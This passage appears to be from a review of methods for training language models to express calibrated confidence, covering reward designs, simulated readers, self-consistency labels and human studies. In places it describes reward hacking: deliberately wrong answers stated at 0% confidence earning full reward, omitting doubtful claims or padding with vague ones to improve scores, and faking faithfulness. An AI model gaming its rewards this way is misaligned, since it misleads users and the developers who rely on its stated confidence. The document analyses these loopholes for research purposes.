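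These labels took little extra work to collect because doctors had already diagnosed the patients, but they include any mistakes the doctors made. The model is given only patients who have one of the four diseases, so its confidence would be too high in an emergency department, where a patient might have something else. It is also given only the results of tests that the patient's doctors chose to order.

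### What people still have to supply

Someone has to write the questions and answer keys, though a program can do this for arithmetic, as Lin and colleagues showed. The other experiments mostly reused public datasets that already had answers. The work per model answer is small, because a developer can reuse each question throughout training. It is much greater for a subject that has no such dataset, especially one where only specialists can write good questions.

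Checking an answer against the key can also give the wrong result. For trivia, Bani-Harouni and colleagues count an answer as right if its word overlap with the key scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the key is "George W. Bush", the answer "George H. W. Bush" scores 0.86 and counts as right, although it names a different president. If the key is "Paris", the answer "It was Paris, the capital of France" scores below 0.3 and counts as wrong. Damani and colleagues require an exact match on HotpotQA, which avoids the first kind of mistake but makes the second more common.

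Such errors bias the model's stated confidence just as raters' mistakes do. A program that is too strict makes the model underconfident, and one that is too lenient makes it overconfident. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. People can correct for it by checking a sample of the program's verdicts, which takes far fewer labels than training on human verdicts would.

People also have to decide what counts as a right answer when the model lacks the information it needs. If someone has removed the relevant paragraph, the model could say "there isn't enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess and state a confidence near zero. Both responses are honest, but if the answer key contains only the original answer, the first earns −1 under RLCR and the second about 0. Tan and colleagues leave open which behaviour developers should want. Someone asking about a drug interaction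 may be much better served by being told that the evidence is missing than by a guess labelled 3%.

A single verdict of right or wrong doesn't work well for questions with several valid answers, or for long answers that are right in one sentence and wrong in the next. Many other questions can have no answer key, such as whether a city should build a tram line or how much blame a general deserves for a defeat, and no later event will settle them. A developer can train on trivia and hope that the habit of stating honest confidence carries over to these questions. The transfer results give some reason for hope, but they come entirely from subjects that have answer keys, where researchers could measure how well the habit transferred.

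## Teaching models to express doubt in long answers

A chat model asked about the mathematician Ada Lovelace might make five claims in its answer, some right and others wrong, and have a different confidence in each. A single confidence level for the whole answer is therefore of little use.

| Claim about Ada Lovelace | Stated confidence | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her father was the poet Lord Byron | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
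| She was born in 1815 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| She published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843 | 80% | right | 0.04 |
| She had four children | 60% | wrong (three) | 0.36 |
| She died in 1851 | 50% | wrong (1852) | 0.25 |

The average Brier score is 0.13. A single number for the paragraph could mean the chance that all five claims are right, which is 21% if they are independent, or the expected share of right claims, which is 75%. The user couldn't tell from either number which claims to look up. Giving every claim the same confidence would score 0.24 at best, and that requires a confidence of 60%, which the model could only have chosen with hindsight. If the model states no confidence at all, readers will probably treat all five claims as certain, as trivia players did with plain statements in a study by Zhou and colleagues. Full certainty would score 0.40.

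One biography can't show whether a model is calibrated, so researchers pool the claims from hundreds of answers and compute ECE. The result depends on how they split the text into claims. "She was born in London in 1815" could be one claim or two, and each extra easy claim raises the measured accuracy. Claims in the same answer also tend to be wrong together, so 10,000 claims from 500 biographies are weaker evidence than answers to 10,000 unrelated questions.

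Checking every claim by hand is slow, so researchers have used models instead. Some use a model to check the text against sources. Others use a model to play the reader, and reward the model that wrote the text when the reader reaches the right conclusion.

### Checking each sentence against sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, showing how likely the sentence was to be correct. They scored sentences because splitting them into single claims would have required an extra step. The training set covered about 6,300 topics that people had raised in real conversations with chatbots, each with the top ten Google results as evidence. Their simpler method uses DPO:

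1. The model writes an answer with no scores.
2. A checker, GPT-4o, compares each sentence with the search results and gives it a score from 0 to 10.
3. A program makes two copies of the answer. One has the checker's scores after the sentences, and the other has random scores that differ from the checker's.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the correctly scored copies so that it learns the format, then use DPO to make it prefer the correct copy to the random one.

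Their other method uses GRPO. The model writes the sentences and scores together, and the checker marks each sentence. If f is the checker's mark and c is the model's score, both from 0 to 1, the reward rises with f ln(c) + (1 − f) ln(1 − c). For a sentence that the checker marks 0.2, this expression equals −1.86 if the model's score is 0.9 and −0.50 if it is 0.2, which is the highest possible value. Calling GPT-4o throughout GRPO would have cost too much, so a frozen copy of the original model marked the sentences.

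The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored the sentences of a fixed text. Rank correlation measures how well the scores order the sentences from least to most accurate, and a value of 1 means the order is perfect.

| Method | Chatbot topics: ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted for scores | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
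| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The trained models were hardly better than the sampling method at ranking sentences by accuracy, but their scores were much better calibrated. They were also about 20 times faster because they wrote the answer only once. Averaging the sampling and DPO scores raised the rank correlation by about 5 points, so the two contain partly different information. The low ECE on biographies is more impressive than the one on chatbot topics because the training set contained no biographies.

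This method needs no human labels in training, only search results and a checker. When a copy of Llama replaced GPT-4o as the checker, DPO did slightly worse but still beat the sampling method. The method's weakness is that the answer's wording doesn't have to change, so a sentence can sound certain but end with a low confidence score, such as 3. The researchers chose numbers because a program can easily hide or flag low-scoring sentences, but they didn't test how human readers interpret the scores.

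### Rewarding the writer for what a reader concludes

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express doubt in its text with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". They call a model calibrated for a particular reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts about related questions after reading its answers. Only the reader's forecasts are scored, so nobody has to decide how much confidence a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" expresses.

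They started with Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and taught it to express confidence at all. It wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and a stronger model merged them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim had appeared. After fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs, the model went through reinforcement learning:

1. A program takes a trivia question with a known answer and turns it into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about" the subject.
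2. The writer produces a paragraph.
3. A reader model receives the question and the paragraph, lists the answers that the paragraph offers, and gives each one a probability.
4. The writer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

If the paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on the right answer, the reward is −0.51. At 20%, the reward is −1.61. If the paragraph leaves out the right answer, the reader's probability for it is zero and the penalty in the formula has no limit. The writer therefore gains by naming several candidates when it isn't sure, and a user can act on that list more easily than on "I don't know".

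The reader had to forecast answers from the paragraph alone, without using its own knowledge. Band and colleagues first had a large model make these forecasts, then trained two smaller models to imitate it, because reading a paragraph is much easier than answering from memory. They also penalised the writing model for moving far from its starting point, to discourage it from exploiting mistakes in the small models.

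The baseline was the same Llama model trained with a reward only for including the right answer. The model trained to improve the reader's forecasts had a much lower ECE and was at least as accurate. This held on trivia and, with simulated readers, on science exams and biomedical questions that were not in the training set. The forecast-trained model's confidences also covered a wide range, so it hadn't simply learned to state its average accuracy everywhere. Its ECE was comparable to that of several methods using GPT-4, although GPT-4 was far more accurate.

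They then gave the trivia paragraphs to crowdworkers, who made their own forecasts under the same instruction to ignore what they already knew. The crowdworkers' results closely matched the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the training also works for human readers, but people were easy to simulate in this case. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, as Band and colleagues point out, and a person and a model told to copy a percentage will usually write the same one.

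The reward depends on a single question per paragraph, so it doesn't directly test the other claims. To see whether those claims were also calibrated, the researchers asked for biographies of 500 people, a task the model hadn't trained on. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, discarded the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. When a biography expressed confidence in words instead of a percentage, Claude 2 converted the words to a probability, guided by a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases. The stated confidence matched accuracy fairly well throughout the biographies, and reinforcement learning improved both calibration and accuracy.

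### A listener that accepts or rejects answers

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a simpler reader, which only decides whether to believe an answer. They prompted Mistral-7B to write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and to express its confidence. A program deleted the answer itself from each text, and a second copy of Mistral, acting as the reader, estimated how likely it would be to accept what remained. Without the deletion, the reader tended to judge the answer from its own knowledge instead of from how sure the text sounded.

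The program counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data. It ranked accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally best, followed by rejected right answers and then accepted wrong answers. This ranking produced about 14,000 pairs for DPO.

After training, the listener's AUROC, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones by tone, rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Training Mistral only to prefer right answers raised the AUROC to just 0.58, so most of its gain came from the listener. The trained models hedged more on wrong answers and gave more detail on right ones. Mistral also abstained on 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, although its training data contained no abstentions. It mostly abstained on questions the original model got wrong.

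Five crowdworkers then decided whether to accept the original and trained Mistral models' answers to 100 questions, as if a teammate in a trivia game had given them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the workers already knew. On the rest, the workers accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers and 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one. The drop in accepted wrong answers is large and statistically significant, but the test used five people and questions with one short answer each.

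One drawback of the ranking is that it pushes the model towards caution, because it treats wrongly trusting an answer as worse than wrongly doubting one. The cutoff at 0.66 also treats an answer that the listener would accept 70% of the time the same as one it would accept 99% of the time. The training rewards whatever makes a listener believe a right answer, including rudeness. For example, when asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." with 100% confidence.

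### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Unlike these methods, which retrain the model that writes the answers, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes only the wording of finished answers. Its method, RALC, starts by measuring confidence, and the version that worked best uses the agreement among 20 sampled answers. Since this figure is usually too high, the researchers fit a correction on answers already marked right or wrong, using 30% of each test set. If the corrected figure is 60%, a program looks up five expressions that readers take to mean about 60%, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

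People disagree about what "likely" means, so the list of expressions records a spread of confidence ratings for each phrase. To build it, the researchers had a model put each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could verify, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small language models then each rated how confident every sentence sounded, three times per sentence.

The table shows the average ECE of the wording for five models from different families. The middle column shows the results of a simple alternative, prompting the model to hedge when it isn't sure.

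| Test | Plain answers | Prompted to hedge | Rewritten by RALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Prompting barely helped, except for Gemma on exam questions, where it cut the error from 0.28 to 0.15. RALC reduced that error to 0.08. When the researchers left out the list of phrases and gave the rewriting model only the target confidence, the wording followed the target less closely, so the phrases help.

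RALC did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. On exam questions, the AUROC based on the answers' wording was 0.51 for plain answers, 0.57 with the hedging prompt and 0.64 with RALC. On reading comprehension it reached only 0.59. As with the repairs to RLHF rewards, much of the gain in ECE probably comes from the model sounding less sure overall.

The test also favours RALC, because the three models that rated the phrases also judged the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues compared these models' ratings with human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.85, but the models' prompt included examples of human ratings from the same source, which may have raised the agreement. No answer was longer than one sentence. Applying the method to the Lovelace biography would require measuring confidence in each claim, and five sentences that each open with a different hedge would be tiring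 to read.

### Whether simulated readers behave like people

Real users may not pay attention to every expression of doubt, as the simulated readers do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, which was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, some dangerously so, including one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a sentence in the answer itself.

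Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence sign averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62, a statistically significant but tiny difference. A reader who took the percentages literally would have thought the answer was probably right at 85% and probably wrong at 30%. None of the four formats worked significantly better than the others on this measure, and participants trusted the percentages less than the high and low labels.

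This looks very different from the trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, in which a hedge usually made players look the answer up. Those players had a decision to make and only the wording to guide them. Warren and colleagues asked for an opinion of one static screenshot, with no decision to make, and they note that this may have made the effects smaller. Someone choosing whether to take a tablet is probably somewhere in between. The crowdworkers who tested the trained models were either told to rely on the text or had their answers removed if they knew the subject, so they were unusually similar to the simulated readers.

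People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues found this in interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29, not in the large experiment. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

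The scores in *LoVeC* have the same ambiguity. Its checker can give a sentence 5 out of 10 because half of it is wrong, and training then teaches the model to state 5, which is also what it should state for a sentence with an even chance of being entirely right. A user would want to treat these sentences differently. A simulated reader that converts "75%" into 0.75 can't reveal such problems. Researchers would need to fit the reader to the judgements of people who misread, skim and bring their own knowledge. A writer model trained with that reader would learn which phrasings such people still understand correctly.

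In the experiment, participants' trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on average when they learned that its answer had been wrong, and rose by less than 0.5 when they learned that it had been right. Trust fell more when the chatbot had signaled high confidence in the wrong answer.

### How the training goes wrong

Blanket hedging can lower ECE, as the model that states 70% for every answer shows, and only a measure of ranking such as AUROC reveals it. The untrained Llama 3 in the *LoVeC* experiment had an ECE of only 0.06 on chatbot topics, but its scores had almost no relation to which sentences were true. Blanket hedging also leads human readers to reject more right answers, but the crowdworkers in the *LACIE* test rejected only one more than before training. The simulated listener rejected many more. It accepted 98% of right answers from the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama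 3 before training and 83% afterwards.

Vague claims are harder to catch because they make a model look more accurate. "She died in the middle of the nineteenth century" is more likely to be right than "She died in 1851" but much less useful. Band and colleagues found that even before reinforcement learning, their model's biographies were more accurate than those of the model rewarded for right answers. They attribute this to a larger share of claims that were correct but less precise. In their sample biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer, the model is "certain" that Byrne had a profound impact on the cars, which hardly anyone could disprove, but unsure whether Byrne, who is South African, was born in Ireland or Scotland. If a researcher discards subjective claims before scoring, as Band and colleagues did, such padding doesn't lower the model's score. Counting the names, dates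 and numbers in each answer before and after training would show whether the answers had become vaguer.

A writer that is scored on its own claims can also improve its score by leaving out difficult ones. An honest model expects an average Brier penalty of 0.16 on the five Lovelace claims. If it drops the number of children and the year of death, it expects 0.10, but the reader learns less. The reward in *LoVeC* has this flaw. Under the published code, a sentence that is certain to be right earns about 33 points, and one with an even chance of being right, honestly scored 5, earns about 28, so cutting the doubtful sentence raises the average. Zhang and colleagues found that answers kept their length and factual accuracy after training. Accuracy should have risen if the model had cut many hard claims, so it probably didn't exploit the flaw much in one pass over the data, though it might with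 longer training.

The reward that Band and colleagues used discourages omission, but only for the kinds of question in the training set, because it heavily penalizes the writer when the paragraph doesn't answer the reader's question. In *LACIE*, omission took the form of abstention. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%. To measure omission in biographies, someone would have to list the facts a good biography should include and count how many appear, because checking the written claims doesn't reveal missing facts.

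Finally, the checker's errors bias the model's confidence, and a test that uses the same checker will not reveal them. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 312 sentences using the same prompt as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rank correlation with their average was 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two people. But a rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so it would have been just as high if GPT-4o had given every sentence one point too many. The average difference between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores would have revealed such leniency. Because the people and GPT-4o used the same prompt, a fact missing from the search results could also have misled both.

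## Using the model's own signals as the label

A model that doesn't know an answer will often give a different one each time, so a developer can label its confidence without a rater or an answer key. The developer samples ten answers to the same question. If seven agree, the label for that answer is 70%, and fine-tuning teaches the model to state 70% in a single reply. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used such samples to raise accuracy by taking the most common answer, and reported that they also gave a usable estimate of uncertainty. It left fine-tuning on the samples to future work.

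Agreement among ten replies to the same question should track accuracy because pre-training encourages calibrated probabilities, as Nakkiran and colleagues argue. Reinforcement learning on answer keys works against this calibration, and after enough of it the replies will agree even when they are wrong. It is therefore better to collect agreement labels before that stage, although they will then describe an earlier and usually weaker version of the model.

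Labels made by counting sampled answers can also be too high. A model that is evenly split between two answers will usually produce an uneven count in ten samples. If the developer picks whichever answer came up more often and uses its share as the label, the label averages 62% when it should be 50%. With 100 samples it still averages 54%. The developer can avoid this by choosing one reply first and then counting how many fresh replies agree with it.

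### Grouping replies by meaning

Before a program can count replies, it has to group those that mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) uses a language model to put two replies in the same group when each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the replies. Entropy is 0 when all the replies mean the same thing and rises as they spread across different meanings.

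| Ten replies, grouped by meaning | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |

The table shows that entropy differs from confidence in an answer. A model split evenly between two answers has lower entropy than one that gives the same answer 70% of the time and spreads the rest across many others. Entropy is therefore a poor basis for a confidence percentage, but it can help decide whether the model should answer at all.

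*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) used semantic entropy as the label for training models to abstain. These models matched or beat models whose abstention training had relied on known answers. The comparison used a new measure that combines accuracy with the share of questions a model attempts, so it doesn't show how closely a model's stated confidence would match its accuracy. *Can LLMs Learn Uncertainty on Their Own?* (2024) also trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to express the uncertainty in their own output, and reported that they did so 45.2% more effectively.

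### Agreement with some help from an answer key

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also taught the model to explain its doubts. They took 90,000 HotpotQA questions, sampled 100 replies to each from Mistral-7B, and grouped replies with similar meanings. The confidence label was the size of the right answer's group, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 compared one reply from each group and wrote a first-person summary of what the model seemed unsure about. They fine-tuned the model on the answer, the summary and the confidence, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 − 2(outcome − confidence)².

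Both stages need an answer key, the first to pick the right reply and the second to compute the reward. The researchers also dropped every question on which none of the 100 replies was right. The fine-tuning data therefore contains no question that the model always gets wrong, and no example of a wrong answer paired with low confidence.

The reward has the loophole that Tan and colleagues described, in which a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns the maximum reward of 1. Mistral doesn't seem to have learned to exploit it, since accuracy on HotpotQA was 35.9% with the reinforcement learning and 37.1% without, but the training took only about an hour.

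Xu and colleagues compared *SaySelf* with simpler methods, including one that trains on agreement alone, on six datasets. Their "ECE" is the average gap between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, not the usual binned measure. Averaged over the datasets, the gap was 0.53 when they asked the untrained model for its confidence, 0.45 when they used agreement among samples, 0.41 after training on agreement alone and 0.34 with the full method. A lower gap doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because the average gap is not a proper scoring rule and a model can also lower it by overstating its confidence.

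A test that includes both questions the supplied text answers and questions it doesn't is easier to interpret. Training on the agreement rate alone taught the model almost nothing about when the text lacked the answer. Its average stated confidence was 45% on answerable questions and 44% on unanswerable ones. After *SaySelf* training, the averages were 74% and 50%.

Training on self-made labels can also change how a model reasons. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) builds confidence labels from a reasoning model's own runs, at points partway through the reasoning, and trains the model only to predict those labels. The trained model can reach the same correct answers with much shorter reasoning, although it was not trained to be brief.

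### Faithful confidence and accurate confidence

An agreement label measures how consistently the model gives an answer, but the developer also wants it to indicate how likely that answer is to be right. Confidence is faithful if it matches the model's consistency, and accurate if it matches how often such answers are right, which is what calibration normally means.

A model might answer each of 100 questions the same way ten times out of ten, with 80 answers right and 20 repeating common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. All 100 answers get a label of 100%. A model that learns these labels perfectly is perfectly faithful, but its ECE is 0.20, and its Brier score is 0.20, against 0.16 for stating 80% throughout. Asking each question a thousand times would not change the labels. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only "confabulations",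 wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which excludes misconceptions the model repeats every time.

It isn't clear how often models consistently give the same wrong answer, but the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In one condition, each model abstained if its two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro then got about 61% right, and scored 0.55 when warned that a wrong answer would lose a point. If the warning didn't lead it to get more questions right, it gave the same wrong answer twice on at most 6% of questions. The same calculation gives at most 12% for GPT-5. Some of these errors will be coincidences, since two matching answers are weak evidence of a settled belief. The models may also have chosen to abstain on other questions where they would have been consistently wrong.

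Agreement probably does worse on questions designed to attract misconceptions. On one such test in the *SaySelf* experiments, sampled agreement had an average gap of 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 a model would get by always stating 50%. Asking the model directly gave 0.34. Agreement did better than asking directly on most of the other datasets. The figures don't show whether the agreement was too high or too low, so we can't tell from them how many of the errors were unanimous.

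Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, made faithfulness the main goal. Their models state a confidence after every sentence. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence by checking how many other sampled replies are consistent with it, and the reward rises as the stated confidence gets closer to that estimate.

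The new idea in RLMF is to have the model judge itself as well. After each reply, the model is prompted to rate from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidences match its internal ones. A program compares this rating with the share of sentences whose stated and internal confidences were within 0.1 of each other. Let Z be 1 minus the squared difference between the rating and that share. If a reply is more faithful than the average for its question, RLMF multiplies the reinforcement for its faithfulness by 1 + Z. For example, if three of such a reply's four sentences were within 0.1, the share is 0.75. A rating of 0.75 then doubles the reinforcement, while a rating of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75.

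The training set had 2,000 questions, mostly about obscure people and works, and the tests covered ten datasets. A model that states its confidence at random gets a faithfulness score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The Brier score here compares the model's internal confidence, estimated from samples, with whether its answers were right.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
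| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| The same, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| The same, after RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| The same, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| The same, after RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

When prompted to hedge if unsure, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The small models scored much higher, and kept their scores when another model turned their percentages into hedges. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary training often left models producing gibberish, which probably explains part of the gain over ordinary training on Qwen.

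The Llama results show why faithfulness and calibration need to be measured separately. RLMF made Llama's stated confidence match its internal confidence more closely than ordinary training did, but that internal confidence predicted less well whether its answers were correct.

Faithfulness is also easy to fake. A model that gives the same vague reply every time and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added two smaller rewards, one for correct answers and one for accurate confidence. They used a language model to compare replies with known answers, so RLMF also needs an answer key. Each added reward has a weight of 1, against 12 for faithfulness, but removing the one for correct answers cut accuracy from 39% to 27% in a preliminary test.

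### Rewarding a model for being sure

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, dispense with the key. For each question they take the ten most likely first tokens and let the model complete a reply from each. They then find the answer in each reply and measure how far the most likely token leads the runner-up, averaged over the answer's tokens. If an answer is one token long, with a probability of 70% against 20% for the next candidate, its score is 0.5. The ranking of the ten replies takes the place of the raters' choices in RLHF. A reward model learns to predict it, and PPO trains the chat model on that reward. A variant uses DPO on the rankings directly.

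Training that ranks a model's answers by its own confidence shifts it towards the answers it was already surest of, whereas teaching it to report its agreement rate leaves the answers alone. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time and a rival 40% of the time, and the favourite is right on 70% of questions and the rival on the rest. A single reply is right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. If training always ranks the favourite first and runs long enough, the model will give it every time, and accuracy will rise to 70%. But on the other 30% of questions, the model will go from being right 40% of the time to always being wrong, and repeated sampling will no longer reveal any doubt.

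The published results come from fairly short training with PPO, and they are mixed.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, common sense | 54.5% → 61.1% | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 53.7% → 58.6% | 0.43 → 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, simpler arithmetic | 79.4% → 78.1% | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school mathematics | 85.6% → 88.1% | 0.12 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simpler arithmetic | 98.1% → 98.8% | 0.07 → 0.08 |

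ECE rose slightly for Gemma, contrary to the paper's summary that the method improves calibration on every task. For Phi-2, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and ECE fell by 5.5, so most of the calibration gain could have come from more right answers at the same confidence. The DPO variant raised Phi-2's ECE to 0.31. In one example, the model kept a wrong answer after training, but its probability for that answer dropped from 99% to 71%, a change a user would want.

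van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce errors where a model is confidently wrong because of gaps in its pre-training, and that repeated rounds could make it drift. They looked for amplified bias and found none when they trained on mathematics or common sense. That test had a judge compare replies to safety-related prompts, though, so it couldn't detect a misconception that had hardened. There is some evidence of damage from longer training. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training on internal signals tends to help at first and can then make performance worse.

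### Checking answers against each other

A developer can find some errors only by comparing a model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a government will fall this year and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it will survive. The two forecasts add up to 120%, so the developer can tell that at least one is wrong before the outcome is known.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a government will fall and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will survive. The second forecast implies a 50% chance of falling, so the obvious repair is to take the midpoint, 60%. The midpoint always has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score than the two forecasts have on average. If the government falls, the midpoint scores 0.16 and the two forecasts average 0.17. If it survives, the figures are 0.36 and 0.37. The gain is always a quarter of the squared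 gap between the two forecasts. A developer could therefore collect thousands of such pairs and train the model towards the midpoints without knowing any outcome.

Other rules of probability can also serve as checks. The chance that the government falls by June can't exceed the chance that it falls by December. The chance that it falls by December must also equal the average of the chance if there is a recession and the chance if there isn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

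A model can pass such checks with uninformative or wrong forecasts. If it assigns 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite, each pair adds up to 100%, and the same is true if it assigns 95% and 5% the wrong way round. If the reward counted only violations, a model could earn it by making its forecasts uninformative. The midpoint method avoids this because it ties the target to the model's own forecasts, but if both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, the midpoint is wrong too.

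An earlier method, CCS, used the same rule on plain statements. It trains a small classifier on a model's internal state so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The rule doesn't determine which of the two is true, because swapping every label leaves the sums unchanged. The classifier could also satisfy the rule by tracking something other than truth, since many other properties have opposite values for a statement and its negation.

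Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger condition. (Jiaxin Wen also led the study of raters misled by persuasive answers.) They look for the set of labels that a pre-trained model finds most mutually predictable, meaning that it can guess each label well after seeing all the others. The search works as follows:

1. Label eight examples at random.
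2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Repair contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that both have the label "true".
4. Keep the change if it improves the total score, which adds up the log probabilities of the labels and subtracts a penalty for contradictions. Otherwise, usually discard it.
5. Repeat, returning to old labels as well as adding new ones.

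The contradiction rule is meant to stop the search from labelling everything "true", which would also be very predictable. Starting the search with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged answers about common misconceptions with 90.9% accuracy after training on the labels it had found, compared with 92.0% after training on the true labels and at best 63% for CCS. For a smaller Llama judging solutions to school mathematics problems, the corresponding accuracies were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67%. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the large model reached 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with crowdworkers' labels. A version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained with a reward model built this way scored about the same overall as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics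 and coding.

The misconceptions result is encouraging for calibration because it suggests that a model which repeats a falsehood may still be able to recognise it. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the answers were in Llama's pre-training text, though they give reasons to doubt that this explains the results. They also measured only whether the labels were right. Labels that the model had found worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, and they suspect this is because the model's labels fit its own understanding of the task. That helps accuracy but could hurt calibration, since the model is likely to be sure of errors that fit its understanding.

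*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that this method, debate between models and repeated self-training all search for the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under the pre-trained model. The supervision therefore comes from the human-written text the model was pre-trained on. If that text repeats a mistake often enough, the most coherent set of labels may include it.

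The search also can't find what a developer wants if the model has no reason to guess it. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. People still have to describe the task, supply the rule about contradictions and check that the model understands the task as they meant it.

### Correcting the scale with a few labels

Confidence labels from the model's own signals often rank answers fairly well but are too high. A developer can correct the scale with a small number of graded answers. The usual method, temperature scaling, converts each confidence c to its log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), divides that by a single number T, and converts the result back to a confidence. With T = 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%, 90% becomes 68%, 70% becomes 57%, and 50% stays the same. The developer chooses the T that gives the best score on the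 graded answers under a proper scoring rule.

A few hundred labels are usually enough to fit T because it is a single number. That is about as many as it takes to notice an error of 10 points. Ni and colleagues needed only 1,000 graded answers to correct confidence from agreement, though they did so by further training rather than by fitting T.

The method fails when all the replies agree, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite and stay infinite when divided by T. One remedy is to add one imaginary reply that agrees and one that disagrees, so that ten out of ten becomes eleven out of twelve, or 92%. In the example with 80 facts and 20 misconceptions, a T of about 1.7 then lowers the confidence in every answer to 80%, which is right on average. But scaling never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so the misconceptions get the same 80% as the facts.

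A temperature T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%, so it raises low confidences even when they are already too high. If a model states 10% on very hard questions and is right on only 2% of them, T = 3 raises its confidence to 32%. Dividing the log-odds by T and also adding a constant can correct this, but requires fitting a second parameter.

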